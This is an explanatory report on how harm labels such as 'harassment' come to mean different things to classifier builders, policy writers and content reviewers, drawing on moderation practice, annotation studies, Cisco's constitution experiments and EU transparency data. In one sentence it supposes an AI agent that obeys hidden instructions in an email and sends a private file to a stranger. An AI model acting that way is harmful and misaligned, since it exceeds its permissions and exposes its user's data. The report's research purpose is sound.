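# When Harm Labels Mean Different Things to Classifier Builders and Frontline Reviewers

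## How harm labels are made, applied and fed back

Harm labels are the category names that organisations use to sort troubling material, such as "harassment" for a social media post, "violent content" for a chatbot conversation, or "moderate harm" for a patient's fall in hospital. A harm taxonomy is a list of these categories with their definitions. Classifier builders write the definitions, or turn them into software (a classifier) that detects matching items. Frontline reviewers, who apply the labels case by case, include content moderators, annotators who label examples for AI developers, nurses who grade incidents, and clinical coders, who translate patients' records into standard codes.

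On a large platform, classifier builders and frontline reviewers are seldom the same people, and they can use the same word for different things. A definition mismatch occurs when reviewers regularly take a label to mean something other than what its builders meant. Online moderation is the easiest place to see how a mismatch arises, because practitioners have described the chain of work in some detail.

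### From a definition to a rulebook

A label starts as somebody's idea of a harm. Policy specialists narrow the idea into a written rule, for instance that users may not harass one another, and other staff then make the rule usable. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, an account by staff at the audio platform Spotify, describe a stack of documents: platform-wide principles at the top, policies for particular products below them, and detailed annotation guidelines at the bottom. In the traditional arrangement, annotators label examples according to the guidelines, and engineers train a model on those examples until it can flag new content. The model has no contact with the policy text. It reproduces patterns in the labels, including any misreading that the annotators shared. (Some companies now give the written policy directly to a language model, which removes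 the annotated dataset from the chain.)

Human reviewers work from enforcement guidelines, the internal rules for applying a policy to particular cases. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* uses a video of poppies to show why reviewers need more than a bare rule. The poppies are harmless, but the audio might bully someone, the title might promise a recipe for opium, or pornography might appear at the 42nd minute. The guidelines specify which of these elements count, how much weight each carries and which one to check first. They also rank violations by severity, list suspect keywords, add regional notes and match each violation to an action.

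According to TSPA's *Policy Models*, companies tend to write much simpler policies for machines than for people because automated systems handle context badly. This is truer of older classifiers than of the language models now in use. Where companies do write separate policies, the same harm has two definitions before reviewers open any cases.

### Who reviews, and what they can see

An item usually reaches a reviewer because an algorithm or a user has flagged it. The reviewer sees the content, some details of the account behind it, and a decision tree, which is a menu of choices with one or more steps. TSPA distinguishes two designs. In a "decision first" tree, the reviewer first chooses the action, such as deleting the post or leaving it alone. In an "information first" tree, the reviewer only records what the content contains, and software determines the action from the combination of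 entries. Decision-first review is faster but risks more errors where a policy is complicated. A detailed information-first tree can be more precise, but it takes longer to complete. A reason code is the category a reviewer records as the ground for a decision.

Many of these reviewers work for outside firms. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* explains that a platform that hires an off-site vendor does not choose the vendor's reviewers or oversee their daily work. Those reviewers may lack information that the platform's own employees can see. Often the platform teaches a few trainers at the vendor, who then teach everyone else, so a moderator may never meet the people who wrote the policy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) describes moderators for companies such as Meta and TikTok as kept "at arm's length" from those companies.

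Moderators who work at a distance from the people who set the rules can learn of changes late. After the actor Burt Reynolds died in 2018, Facebook made an exception to its rules for a revealing photograph of him that people were posting in tribute. According to BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, outsourced moderators learned of the exception four days later. Until then they kept deleting the picture, correctly applying the rule as they knew it. Time pressure also matters. The University of Queensland (2025) reported on interviews with moderators in India, who often prioritized whatever took the least time to assess.

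Builders also lack context. Palla and colleagues say that collaboration was often limited between the policy experts who wrote the guidelines and the machine learning teams who turned them into datasets. An engineer who receives a finished dataset sees the items and their labels, but cannot tell a considered judgement from a guess unless somebody recorded the reviewers' reasons.

Not every platform works this way. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* page states that its reviewers learn the rationale behind its policies as well as the rules. On small platforms, moderators and policy writers may meet weekly to discuss hard cases. Large platforms are automating more of their review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that its share was due to grow. *Meta's Content Moderation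 Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by November, Meta employees were complaining that the new systems missed nuance, particularly outside English. The company replied that the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans in its latest tests. Counting mistakes requires a set of correct labels, and those labels depend on someone's interpretation of the policy.

### How decisions come back

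Reviewers' decisions also provide information about the reviewers, the policy and the classifier. The most common check is to have someone review a sample of the items again. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* also describes a check in which quality staff add to the ordinary queue items with gold labels, meaning labels that the organisation treats as correct. User appeals are a third source of information. They mostly reveal content that moderators should have left alone, and appealed cases differ from typical ones.

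These checks produce an audit score and an error report for any mistakes. TSPA sorts the errors into false positives, false negatives, technical failures and "wrong selection", which covers both a wrong action and an action under the wrong policy. However, an audit score measures agreement with the checker. If the checker is on the same team as the original reviewer and misreads the label in the same way, the audit will not catch the error.

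Platforms sometimes train classifiers on past enforcement actions, which is one reason TSPA gives for wanting reviewers to select the exact sub-category and not merely the right outcome. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data after a policy revision is often impractical. A model can therefore learn from labels that reviewers assigned under two definitions of the same word.

### Four stages of measurement

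Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy, and their vocabulary suits harm labels well. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science for evaluating AI systems. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) applies the framework to annotation, drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The framework's four stages map onto the moderation pipeline roughly as follows.

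| Stage | Task | In content moderation | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematization | Define the concept | Policy and taxonomy | Policy writers |
| Operationalization | Build the instrument | Guidelines, decision trees, classifier | Operations staff and engineers |
| Application | Use the instrument on items | Flagging and labelling | Classifier and reviewers |
| Interrogation | Check the result | Audits, appeals, tests against gold labels | Quality staff and engineers |

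Wallach and colleagues treat both classifiers and annotation guidelines as measurement instruments. A platform that runs a classifier alongside human review therefore has two instruments for what it assumes is one concept, and each can give consistent results that differ from the other's. Wallach and colleagues also observe that machine learning teams often build an instrument from a loose idea without first defining the concept explicitly. For example, the crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, had only a high-level definition. They had to decide for themselves such things as whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

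The last stage involves separate checks for reliability (whether repeated labelling gives the same result) and validity (whether the label captures the intended concept). Teams often treat agreement among annotators as proof of both. Harvey and colleagues consider this a mistake, because annotators can all misread the concept in the same way.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes two panels of annotators who rated the same items. Each panel was internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of a maximum of 1. Yet an AI judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The result comes from a single dataset and does not establish that either panel was right, but it does show that two internally consistent panels may not be interchangeable, which their reliability scores alone would not reveal.

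Validity also depends on whose concept is the standard. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, separate disputes over how to measure an agreed concept from disputes over the concept itself, which they regard as debates about values. A moderator who believes that citizens should be free to insult their politicians is disagreeing about the concept, which is different from hitting the wrong key. Her definition may be the better one, so after finding a mismatch, someone still has to decide which side should change.

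### Slips and mismatches

A slip is a one-off mistake, such as a misclick or a tired reviewer skimming past the offending sentence. Slips occur across all kinds of items, whereas a mismatch in what a label means shifts labels in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the underlying statistics with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

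*measured height = true height + error*

If errors in measuring a person's height average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, so averaging more profiles gives a more precise estimate that is still too high. Similarly, collecting several harm labels per item and keeping the majority label removes most slips if they are rare, but it leaves a widely shared misreading in place and discards the minority votes that might have exposed it.

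In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated data for which they knew every correct label. They created 3,000 items, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest, against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the coders' errors were random, the network largely ignored them and scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. In that case, at lower levels of agreement, its score against the corrupted labels was too high because those labels contained the same error.

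The level of agreement below which scores became inflated depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the true label. Where that link was weak, scores could be inflated even when agreement exceeded 0.8 on a chance-corrected scale, a level the field treated as safe. Real coders mix both kinds of error, and the simulation tested only one simple pattern. The mechanism is still general, because a learning algorithm fits regularities in its training data, including a consistent mismatch in the labels.

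*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of toxicity labelling, warns that careless errors are hard to distinguish from deeper disagreements, whose sources range from vague wording to the reviewer's own background. One way to tell them apart is to give the same reviewer the same item again some weeks later. A misclick will probably not recur and a settled reading probably will, although one person can answer differently on different days when a comment is borderline. Another way is to look at who makes the error, since TSPA notes that a whole group of reviewers may make the same mistake if their office missed a training update.

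### One post, two readings

Suppose someone posts, "Councillor Dale is a gutless, lying clown." Insults like this are close to political defamation, which definitions of harassment can treat differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared several definitions of harm categories by having a language model apply each to the same conversations. For harassment, the most detailed definition differed from shorter ones on boundary cases that included political defamation.

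Suppose the policy writer means "harassment" to cover degrading abuse of any named person, including officeholders. The reviewers at the vendor take it to mean the hounding of private individuals, and they regard abuse of politicians as rough but ordinary political speech. Engineers trained the classifier on examples labelled by the policy team, and it flags a post that degrades a named politician. The reviewer selects "no action", although the policy writer would have deleted the post. A colleague at the vendor who audited the decision would pass it, while the policy team would count it as a false negative. Because the post stays up, its author has no reason to appeal. If the company later retrains the classifier on its reviewers' decisions, the post will be included as an example of acceptable speech, and the next version will tend to flag fewer posts like it.

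An overall error rate would reveal little about whether reviewers read a rule differently from its writer. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 posts, including 400 insults to politicians that the policy forbids. The first team gets 4 percent of its decisions wrong, spread evenly across the posts. The second makes no random errors but reads "harassment" too narrowly to cover those insults. The policy team would overturn 400 decisions from each, so both score 96 percent, but the first team wrongly clears about 16 of the insults and the second clears all 400. A classifier trained on the first team's labels would still learn the policy writer's rule despite the random errors, while one trained on the second team's would learn an exemption for politicians that isn't in the policy.

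A mismatch can also affect only the platform or only the classifier. Another reviewer might agree that the post should go but, thinking that harassment concerns private people, file it under "hate speech". If both categories lead to deletion, the policy writer gets the intended outcome on the platform, but the reason code is wrong, and a hate speech classifier may later train on it. Conversely, a company that never retrains on its reviewers' decisions can leave a great deal of abuse online without harming its classifier. The effect of a mismatch on reviewers' actions (what they remove, leave up or escalate) therefore needs separate evidence from its effect on their feedback (the audit scores, error reports and training labels from which the builders learn).

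## How one category comes to have several definitions

Cisco had three separate definitions of "harassment", according to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (May 2026), by Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda, who work on AI security there. The first was a two-paragraph description in the company's public taxonomy. The second was a workbook of the human review team's rulings on difficult cases, such as criticism at work, remarks about public figures and users venting at a chatbot. The third was in the program code, in the prompt that told a language model how to classify conversations. The three contradicted one another on, for example, whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment.

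Each document had its own readership (customers, annotators and a model). Unless someone copies every new ruling across, documents like these drift apart.

Google's developer documentation is a public example. Developers who build on Gemini models can adjust filters for harassment and hate speech, but Google defines those categories differently on different pages. The table compares an older page for the Gemini API with a newer API page, *Safety settings*, and with *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's cloud service.

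| Page | Harassment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Older API page | Negative or harmful comments targeting identity or protected attributes | Rude, disrespectful or profane content |
| Cloud page | Threatening, intimidating, bullying or abusive comments targeting another individual | Negative or harmful comments targeting identity or protected attributes |
| Newer API page | Abuse, threats, or content meant to bully, torment or ridicule | Promoting violence or hatred against people because of certain attributes |

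The older API page defines harassment in the same words the cloud page uses for hate speech. A Google reference page uses nearly the same wording for the categories "derogatory" and "toxicity" in PaLM, an earlier family of models, so somebody may have carried the old definitions over to new names. Reviewers whose guidelines were based on one page would look for different things from reviewers whose guidelines were based on another, although the pages don't show whether the filters themselves behave differently.

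### Six definitions for the same conversations

Berlin and Swanda merged their three documents into one, which they call a constitution. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. Under it, the label applies only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. Where the old documents conflicted, staff debated the point and recorded a ruling.

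They then compared the constitution with five shorter definitions. Four came from published taxonomies: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's AEGIS, and AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The fifth was Cisco's own paragraph-length definition. One language model, GPT-5.4, applied all six to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. Because the same model did all the labelling, the labels should differ mostly because of the definitions' wording.

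For hate speech, any two sources disagreed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they disagreed on 209 to 587 per 1,000, so at the top of that range two definitions of the same category disagreed more often than they agreed. Harassment fell between hate speech and non-violent crime.

Differences in the written definitions explain much of this. OpenAI's closest category to non-violent crime covers advice on illicit acts, unless the content also refers to violence or to obtaining a weapon. Llama Guard's version includes arson and the production of unlicensed firearms. Nvidia divides the same material among three categories, one of which includes encouraging people to use tobacco or alcohol. Cisco counts film piracy as a non-violent crime, while Llama Guard has a separate category for intellectual property.

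Hate speech is narrower, and all the definitions tie it to characteristics such as race or religion. Berlin and Swanda attribute the agreement to that tight boundary. The test material may also have helped, because HarmBench has no hate speech category. Perhaps few of its conversations were borderline cases, and a request for hacking instructions is not hate speech under any definition.

Definitions of harassment differ on who is protected from insults. OpenAI's covers harassing language towards "any target", and its hate speech definition adds that hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, is harassment. AILuminate allows responses that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. The post calling Councillor Dale a gutless, lying clown would probably count as harassment under OpenAI's definition but be allowed under AILuminate's.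 Neither Llama Guard 3 nor AILuminate has a category named harassment, so Berlin and Swanda assembled one for each from parts of other categories. Some of the disagreement they measured may come from how they combined those parts.

Cisco derived its own paragraph from the constitution, but the two also differed substantially on harassment and non-violent crime. The paragraph left out the rulings on boundary cases, which determined much of what each category covered. A customer or new annotator who has only the paragraph therefore has a different definition, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

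The test set HarmBench names its categories but gives no criteria for where each one ends. Promptfoo and Garak, two widely used tools for attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, include HarmBench material. According to Berlin and Swanda, anyone who tests a product with these tools inherits HarmBench's undocumented boundaries.

### People and models reading one document

Human annotators still disagreed when they all worked from a single detailed document. Four annotators labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full constitution. Berlin and Swanda counted how often a fixed group of three of them failed to agree unanimously, and did the same for three leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The figures are conversations per 1,000 without a unanimous label, and cover only the user's intent.

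| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In a set of 392 conversations, the gap for non-violent crime is roughly 118 split decisions versus 33. The gap for harassment is about two conversations, too few to show much.

Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent. They found that annotators often picked one category when they should have judged each separately. An annotator might mark a conversation as "financial harm" and leave non-violent crime blank. One request was for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Only two of the four annotators marked it as harassment, and the other two had probably marked it as hate speech.

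Annotators also reacted to alarming language without checking for the required elements. Two of the four labelled a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although the request named no target. Others flagged political criticism of public figures.

The rule on piracy may account for much of the human disagreement over non-violent crime. When a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, three of the four annotators did not flag the request, even though the constitution lists piracy. The paper counts 100 similar cases. Berlin and Swanda think the annotators relied on a feeling that piracy isn't really crime. If so, they were using a different definition of crime from the constitution's, rather than making repeated mistakes. A test set with fewer piracy requests might have produced a much smaller gap between people and models.

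The comparison also favoured the models because each model call required a yes or no on a single category, while the annotators had to apply the whole taxonomy to each conversation, which encourages choosing the best fit. Their disadvantage could shrink if they also worked through one category at a time.

Cisco sells AI security products and has a commercial interest in a method that replaces human labelling. It also judges annotators against its own constitution. An annotator who leaves out piracy is wrong by that document but would be right under a taxonomy that puts piracy in another category. Cisco has not released the constitutions because, it says, their examples could help attackers, so outsiders cannot check whether the annotators misread a clear rule or were given an unclear one.

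The constitution has sometimes been the outlier. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures from harassment. On HarmBench, that version missed 26 conversations, including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Cisco's later revisions, based on other data, reduced the share of harassment that the constitution missed from 65 to 48 percent.

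HarmBench consists of requests written as tests. To see how definitions perform on ordinary traffic, Berlin and Swanda used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each of the three categories, they took 200 conversations that their system flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it did not. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once with Cisco's paragraph and once with the constitution. The researchers then weighted the results to match how rare harmful content is in practice.

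With the paragraph, the other models disagreed with Opus 4.6 on roughly 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and category. With the constitution, the rate fell below 3 for Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The largest improvement was in GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreements over harassing intent, which fell 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, improved less. In 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus, it had flagged too much, typically because it matched harmful keywords and overlooked the exclusions that followed them.

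These figures show greater reliability but do not establish validity. The harassment constitution allows a conversation to be flagged only when every element is unambiguously present, and it excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI. Under those rules the sample contained as few as 16 cases of harassment. Models that rarely flag anything will agree on most conversations even if the boundary is in the wrong place.

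Even with a 300-line constitution, the three strongest models produced 191 disagreements. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand, and in most of them each model had cited a different provision. For example, one model might cite a rule about the presence of slurs, and another an exemption for educational discussion.

### Choices that split a meaning

Some definitions differ because their builders used the same word for different things. A harassment label can describe what a user is trying to do or what a text contains. Berlin and Swanda record the two separately. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent, even if the chatbot refuses. Someone who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may have no such intent and still receive harassing material in the reply. An employer might want a record of the first user, while a consumer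 service might only want to block the text in the second case. If the system has only one "harassment" label, a reviewer has to guess whether the builder meant intent or content.

Taxonomy publishers make this choice differently, often without saying so. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies. They classed 104 as describing a model's output, 25 as describing a user's intent and 15 as describing the user's own situation. The other 30 were too vague to class, mostly because the publisher gave a name but no definition. All 14 of Llama Guard's categories describe responses, while all 14 rules from Anthropic's usage policy describe what users may not do.

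The total for output is probably somewhat high because Egal and Taskin include Google's ShieldGemma classifier, whose definitions begin "The prompt shall not contain or seek generation of". But their main finding does not depend on the exact count. None of the categories they could classify covers a child telling a chatbot that somebody is hurting her. Several of the lists include "child abuse" as a kind of forbidden material. A reviewer who applied that label to the child's message would be using the ordinary meaning of the words, but the system would treat a report of abuse as prohibited content.

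A related choice is whether to judge the prompt, the response or both together. Llama Guard uses one taxonomy for prompts and responses. BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers, assigns a single set of labels to each pair, so the labels don't show which half was harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems, uses separate test sets for prompts and responses. It leaves hate speech out of the response set because most of its hateful prompts were statements, and models' replies tended to agree with them without adding anything new.

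Categories can also mix causes with consequences. Suppose an AI agent reads an email containing hidden instructions, obeys them and sends a private file to a stranger. This could accurately be labelled "malicious instructions" (the source of the risk), "unauthorised action" (the agent's behaviour) or "privacy breach" (the result). *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for such agents, attributes overlapping labels to lists that mix these three kinds of category, and gives each kind its own field. Collections of AI accidents have the same problem. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some taxonomies sort incidents by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

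When an item involves more than one harm, a rule of one label per item forces reviewers to choose between them. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine safety datasets into a collection of 32,460 conversations with 15 harm categories. More than one category applied to 35 percent of the unsafe conversations. The researchers could not simply translate the old labels into the new scheme, so they relabelled every conversation. Three language models agreed completely on both safety and categories for 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the other 12,327.

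Mo and colleagues then tested existing safety classifiers on the collection. One version of Llama Guard 3 correctly distinguished safe from unsafe content 70 percent of the time, but it scored only 3.9 out of 100 on naming the right categories, by a measure that penalises both missing and wrong labels. After training on the new scheme, the same model scored 68.8. Training also improved its general detection, but the size of the jump suggests that much of the original failure came from the model having learned a different list of categories.

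Attempts to improve harm taxonomies keep adding new ones. Waibl and colleagues found existing taxonomies too detailed, incomplete or unbalanced, with several categories for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. They created their own taxonomy of 11 categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, adopts the MLCommons taxonomy but notes that many organisations still use custom definitions that differ from it.

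A category can also come with a grade, and people may disagree about what the grade measures. Google says its Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as violent content than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second describes worse violence. Google's cloud service scores probability and severity separately, and its default setting uses both. A reviewer who sees "harassment: high" could reasonably think the abuse is serious, when the builder meant that the classifier was confident.

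### The European Union's catch-all

Most taxonomies also need a residual category, such as "other violation", for cases that their builders did not foresee. It works if reviewers use it only when nothing else fits. In the European Union's public record of content moderation, the boundary between the residual category and the specific ones is unclear.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to the users concerned. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) describes how this duty covers action against both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own terms. Platforms must also send each explanation, called a statement of reasons, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, whose front page shows 3.7 billion statements in 180 days. The category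 that platforms report most often is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms, requires one main category for each statement. Platforms may add further categories and more specific keywords. The database leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so the main category is the best available clue to which rule a platform enforced.

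In *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (October 2026), Ranucci, Leijten and Graus count seventeen categories, of which fourteen name a type of harm, such as violence or scams, and three are residual. The Commission's guide lists sixteen, omitting "not captured by any high-level category". The keywords under "other violation" include adult sexual material, nudity, age-specific restrictions, and goods or services that the platform does not permit. Yet "protection of minors" also has a keyword for age restrictions, and unsafe or prohibited products have their own category.

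Even if the Commission removed those duplicates, the categories would still overlap, because anything that a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of its terms. A platform that removes a fraudulent advertisement can truthfully report it as a scam or as a violation of its terms, and Ranucci and colleagues found no rule for choosing between the two. The word "other" in "other violation" suggests that the specific category should come first, but the overlapping keywords undercut that reading. The specific categories also contain residual options. The list in Samsung's *DSA Annual Transparency Report February 2026* has an entry under "violence" for anything that no other sub-category captures, so an unusual violent post could go there or under "other violation".

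Ranucci and colleagues also tested the categories on 447 policy documents from 31 large online services. They divided the documents into passages and had a language model, GPT-4.1, assign every category that applied to each passage. Of its 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4 percent) were to "other violation", the only category that appeared for all 31 services. The model assigned "other violation" alongside "scams and/or fraud" in 352 passages. It used the other two residual categories only 31 times and 5 times, much as one would expect for leftovers.

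The validation of this experiment is weak. One of the researchers, who has no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages and agreed with only about three in ten of the categories the model assigned (precision 0.298). For "other violation", precision was 0.12. The 21.4 percent figure is therefore probably too high, and with a single annotator there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement came from the model, the person or the categories. Ranucci and colleagues give more weight to the overlap in the official keywords, which anyone can check by reading them. Their study compares written rules with written categories and contains no evidence about how moderators choose categories.

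Some use of the residual category may have an innocent reason. Platforms' terms include rules on things like verifying sellers' identities or who may open an account. If a marketplace suspends a seller for missing paperwork, none of the fourteen harm categories describes the decision. "Other violation" is then the correct choice, but in the database it looks the same as a scam that somebody carelessly filed there. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second compulsory field for the kind of rule involved, so that platforms would use the harm categories only where there was a harm.

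The Commission's guide has separate fields for the ground of a decision and its category, so a platform can give its own terms as the ground and still choose "violence" as the category. Kaushal and colleagues estimate that more than 99.8 percent of statements in the database rely on a platform's own terms and not on a law. Ranucci and colleagues cite this estimate and present it as catch-all reporting, but it shows only that platforms rarely invoke the law, not how often they choose the residual category.

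The categories have also changed. An older version of the official list, which one company reproduced in its *transparency report 2025*, had a separate category for pornography or sexualised content. The current list puts adult sexual material under "other violation". A platform that removed the same pictures under both lists could report a fall in pornography and a rise in "other" violations.

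## Why reviewers read the same definition differently

Two reviewers can apply the same definition to the same post and choose different labels. The manager's response should depend on the cause. Retraining helps a reviewer who has forgotten a rule. It does not help if the rule has a gap, or if the reviewer understands the rule and thinks it is wrong.

Managers do not always check why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on annotation managers who often treated low agreement as bad work, rejected the labels of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay for them. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from unclear instructions or from items that nobody could label with confidence, and replacement annotators would have the same problems.

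### Five sources of disagreement

From their literature review and interviews, Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of faulty or conflicting labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity.

An error means the annotator did not follow the instructions. Some crowdworkers cheat to finish faster, but the interviewees mostly described honest mistakes by people who were tired or had taken a shortcut, such as judging the sentiment of a passage from a few keywords.

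Ambiguity means that the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, including references to a woman wanting sex. People in court interrupt one another, so the same reference could appear three times in one exchange, and the researchers did not know whether to record it once or three times. They decided to label longer stretches of text, which they expected to raise agreement. As a result, their data no longer showed repetition, even though hearing a remark five times probably affects listeners more than hearing it once.

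In cases of impossibility, the item itself lacks information the reviewer needs, and a longer rulebook would not supply it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbots' replies to messages about mental health. One psychiatrist pointed out that the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, so a rater has to imagine who is receiving it.

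A label is subjective when it depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions. Subjectivity affects even tasks that sound factual, such as recording a person's skin tone from a photograph.

Identity differs from the others because the problem is who produced the label, regardless of what the label says. Suppose a company pays people to say which of two chatbot replies they prefer, and one worker has another chatbot choose. That chatbot might choose the reply most people would, but its choice is not evidence of what people prefer. Two interviewees were struggling to stop crowdworkers from using AI this way.

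The interviewees were all researchers in North America who worked on law, education or general machine learning. Their list may therefore be more useful for designing a labelling project than for understanding the pressures on a moderator at an outside vendor.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories. Operational failure is misunderstanding the task or doing it wrongly. Policy ambiguity is wording that leaves room for interpretation, such as a ban on "offensive language" that does not say whether a teacher may quote it. Value pluralism means people hold different views about what is harmful. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

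| Harvey and colleagues | Oesterling and colleagues | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Operational failure | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove some of them |
| Ambiguity | Policy ambiguity | Clarify the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | No equivalent | Reprocess or remove the data |
| Subjectivity | Value pluralism | Harvey: improve the instructions or categories. Oesterling: deliberate about how to include different views |
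| Identity | No equivalent | Remove annotators from outside the intended group |

The schemes differ most on values. Harvey and colleagues suggest handling subjectivity the same way as ambiguity. This makes sense for a platform enforcing its own rules, which is usually entitled to decide what counts as harmful and only needs to write its answer down. It doesn't suit an AI developer who wants to learn what the public considers harmful, because instructions that impose an answer would prevent the developer from finding out.

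A moderator who sees one message without the conversation around it may be unable to tell a threat from a joke between friends. A manager whose categories include failure, ambiguity and values, but not impossibility, might then rewrite the policy when the moderator only needed to see the previous message.

Harvey and colleagues propose two ways to tell the sources apart. One is to let annotators say that an item cannot be labelled, which separates impossibility from ambiguity. The other is to have people label the same items twice, some time apart. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 reported doing this. Relabelling should expose careless mistakes, and Harvey and colleagues hope it can also separate ambiguity from subjectivity, presumably because people's values change less than their readings of a vague rule. That use is less certain, since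 a reviewer who has settled on one reading of a vague rule may also apply it consistently.

### Inferring a reviewer's rules from the labels

Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. This takes time, and people often cannot report accurately why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer those reasons from the labels, using Annotator Policy Models. Each model is a small set of rules that imitates how a single annotator labels.

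To build a vocabulary of concepts, the researchers first had a language model, GPT-4o, list every safety-relevant word or phrase in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software then marked each concept as present or absent in each text, with about ten present on average. The marks show only what a text mentions. Annotators judge whether a mention of drugs, for example, is harmful, and the next step models that judgement.

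For each annotator, the researchers fitted a simple model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts. One version is a list of rules, any of which is enough to make a text unsafe. Part of the list for GPT-4o, which was itself one of the annotators, reads:

*weaponry OR explosives and explosive devices OR (drug types AND exchange of goods or services)*

The other version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of the concepts present. If *x* is 1 for a concept that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the model predicts "unsafe" when

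*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈₃x₄₈₃ > threshold*, with no weight below zero.

In both versions, a text is safe unless it contains something that counts against it, and nothing in it can count in its favour. This keeps the rules readable and excludes absurd ones, such as "safe if it mentions food", but it makes exemptions awkward to express. An annotator who objects to slurs except in a history lesson is following a rule of the form "slur and not educational", which the model can only approximate by combining features that are present in the text.

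The last step compares two sets of rules. A rule that appears in only one annotator's set may explain why the two annotators disagree. To find where an annotator departs from the experts, the researchers fit another model to the gold labels and look for rules that appear only in the annotator's set.

The first tests of the method used language models as annotators. In one, GPT-4o was told to play "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and then "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. From the labels alone, the method identified only drug-related concepts as distinctive of Alice and only weapon-related concepts as distinctive of Bob. The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case because few real reviewers differ so neatly.

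The paper's summary reports that the models were over 80 percent accurate, but for the five AI annotators, accuracy ranged from 71 to 83 percent on BeaverTails questions about drugs and weapons, and from 74 to 80 percent on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. A model can also have fairly high accuracy while missing many unsafe texts. For one annotator, Qwen3-4B, the list of rules identified only 47 percent of the BeaverTails texts that the annotator had marked unsafe.

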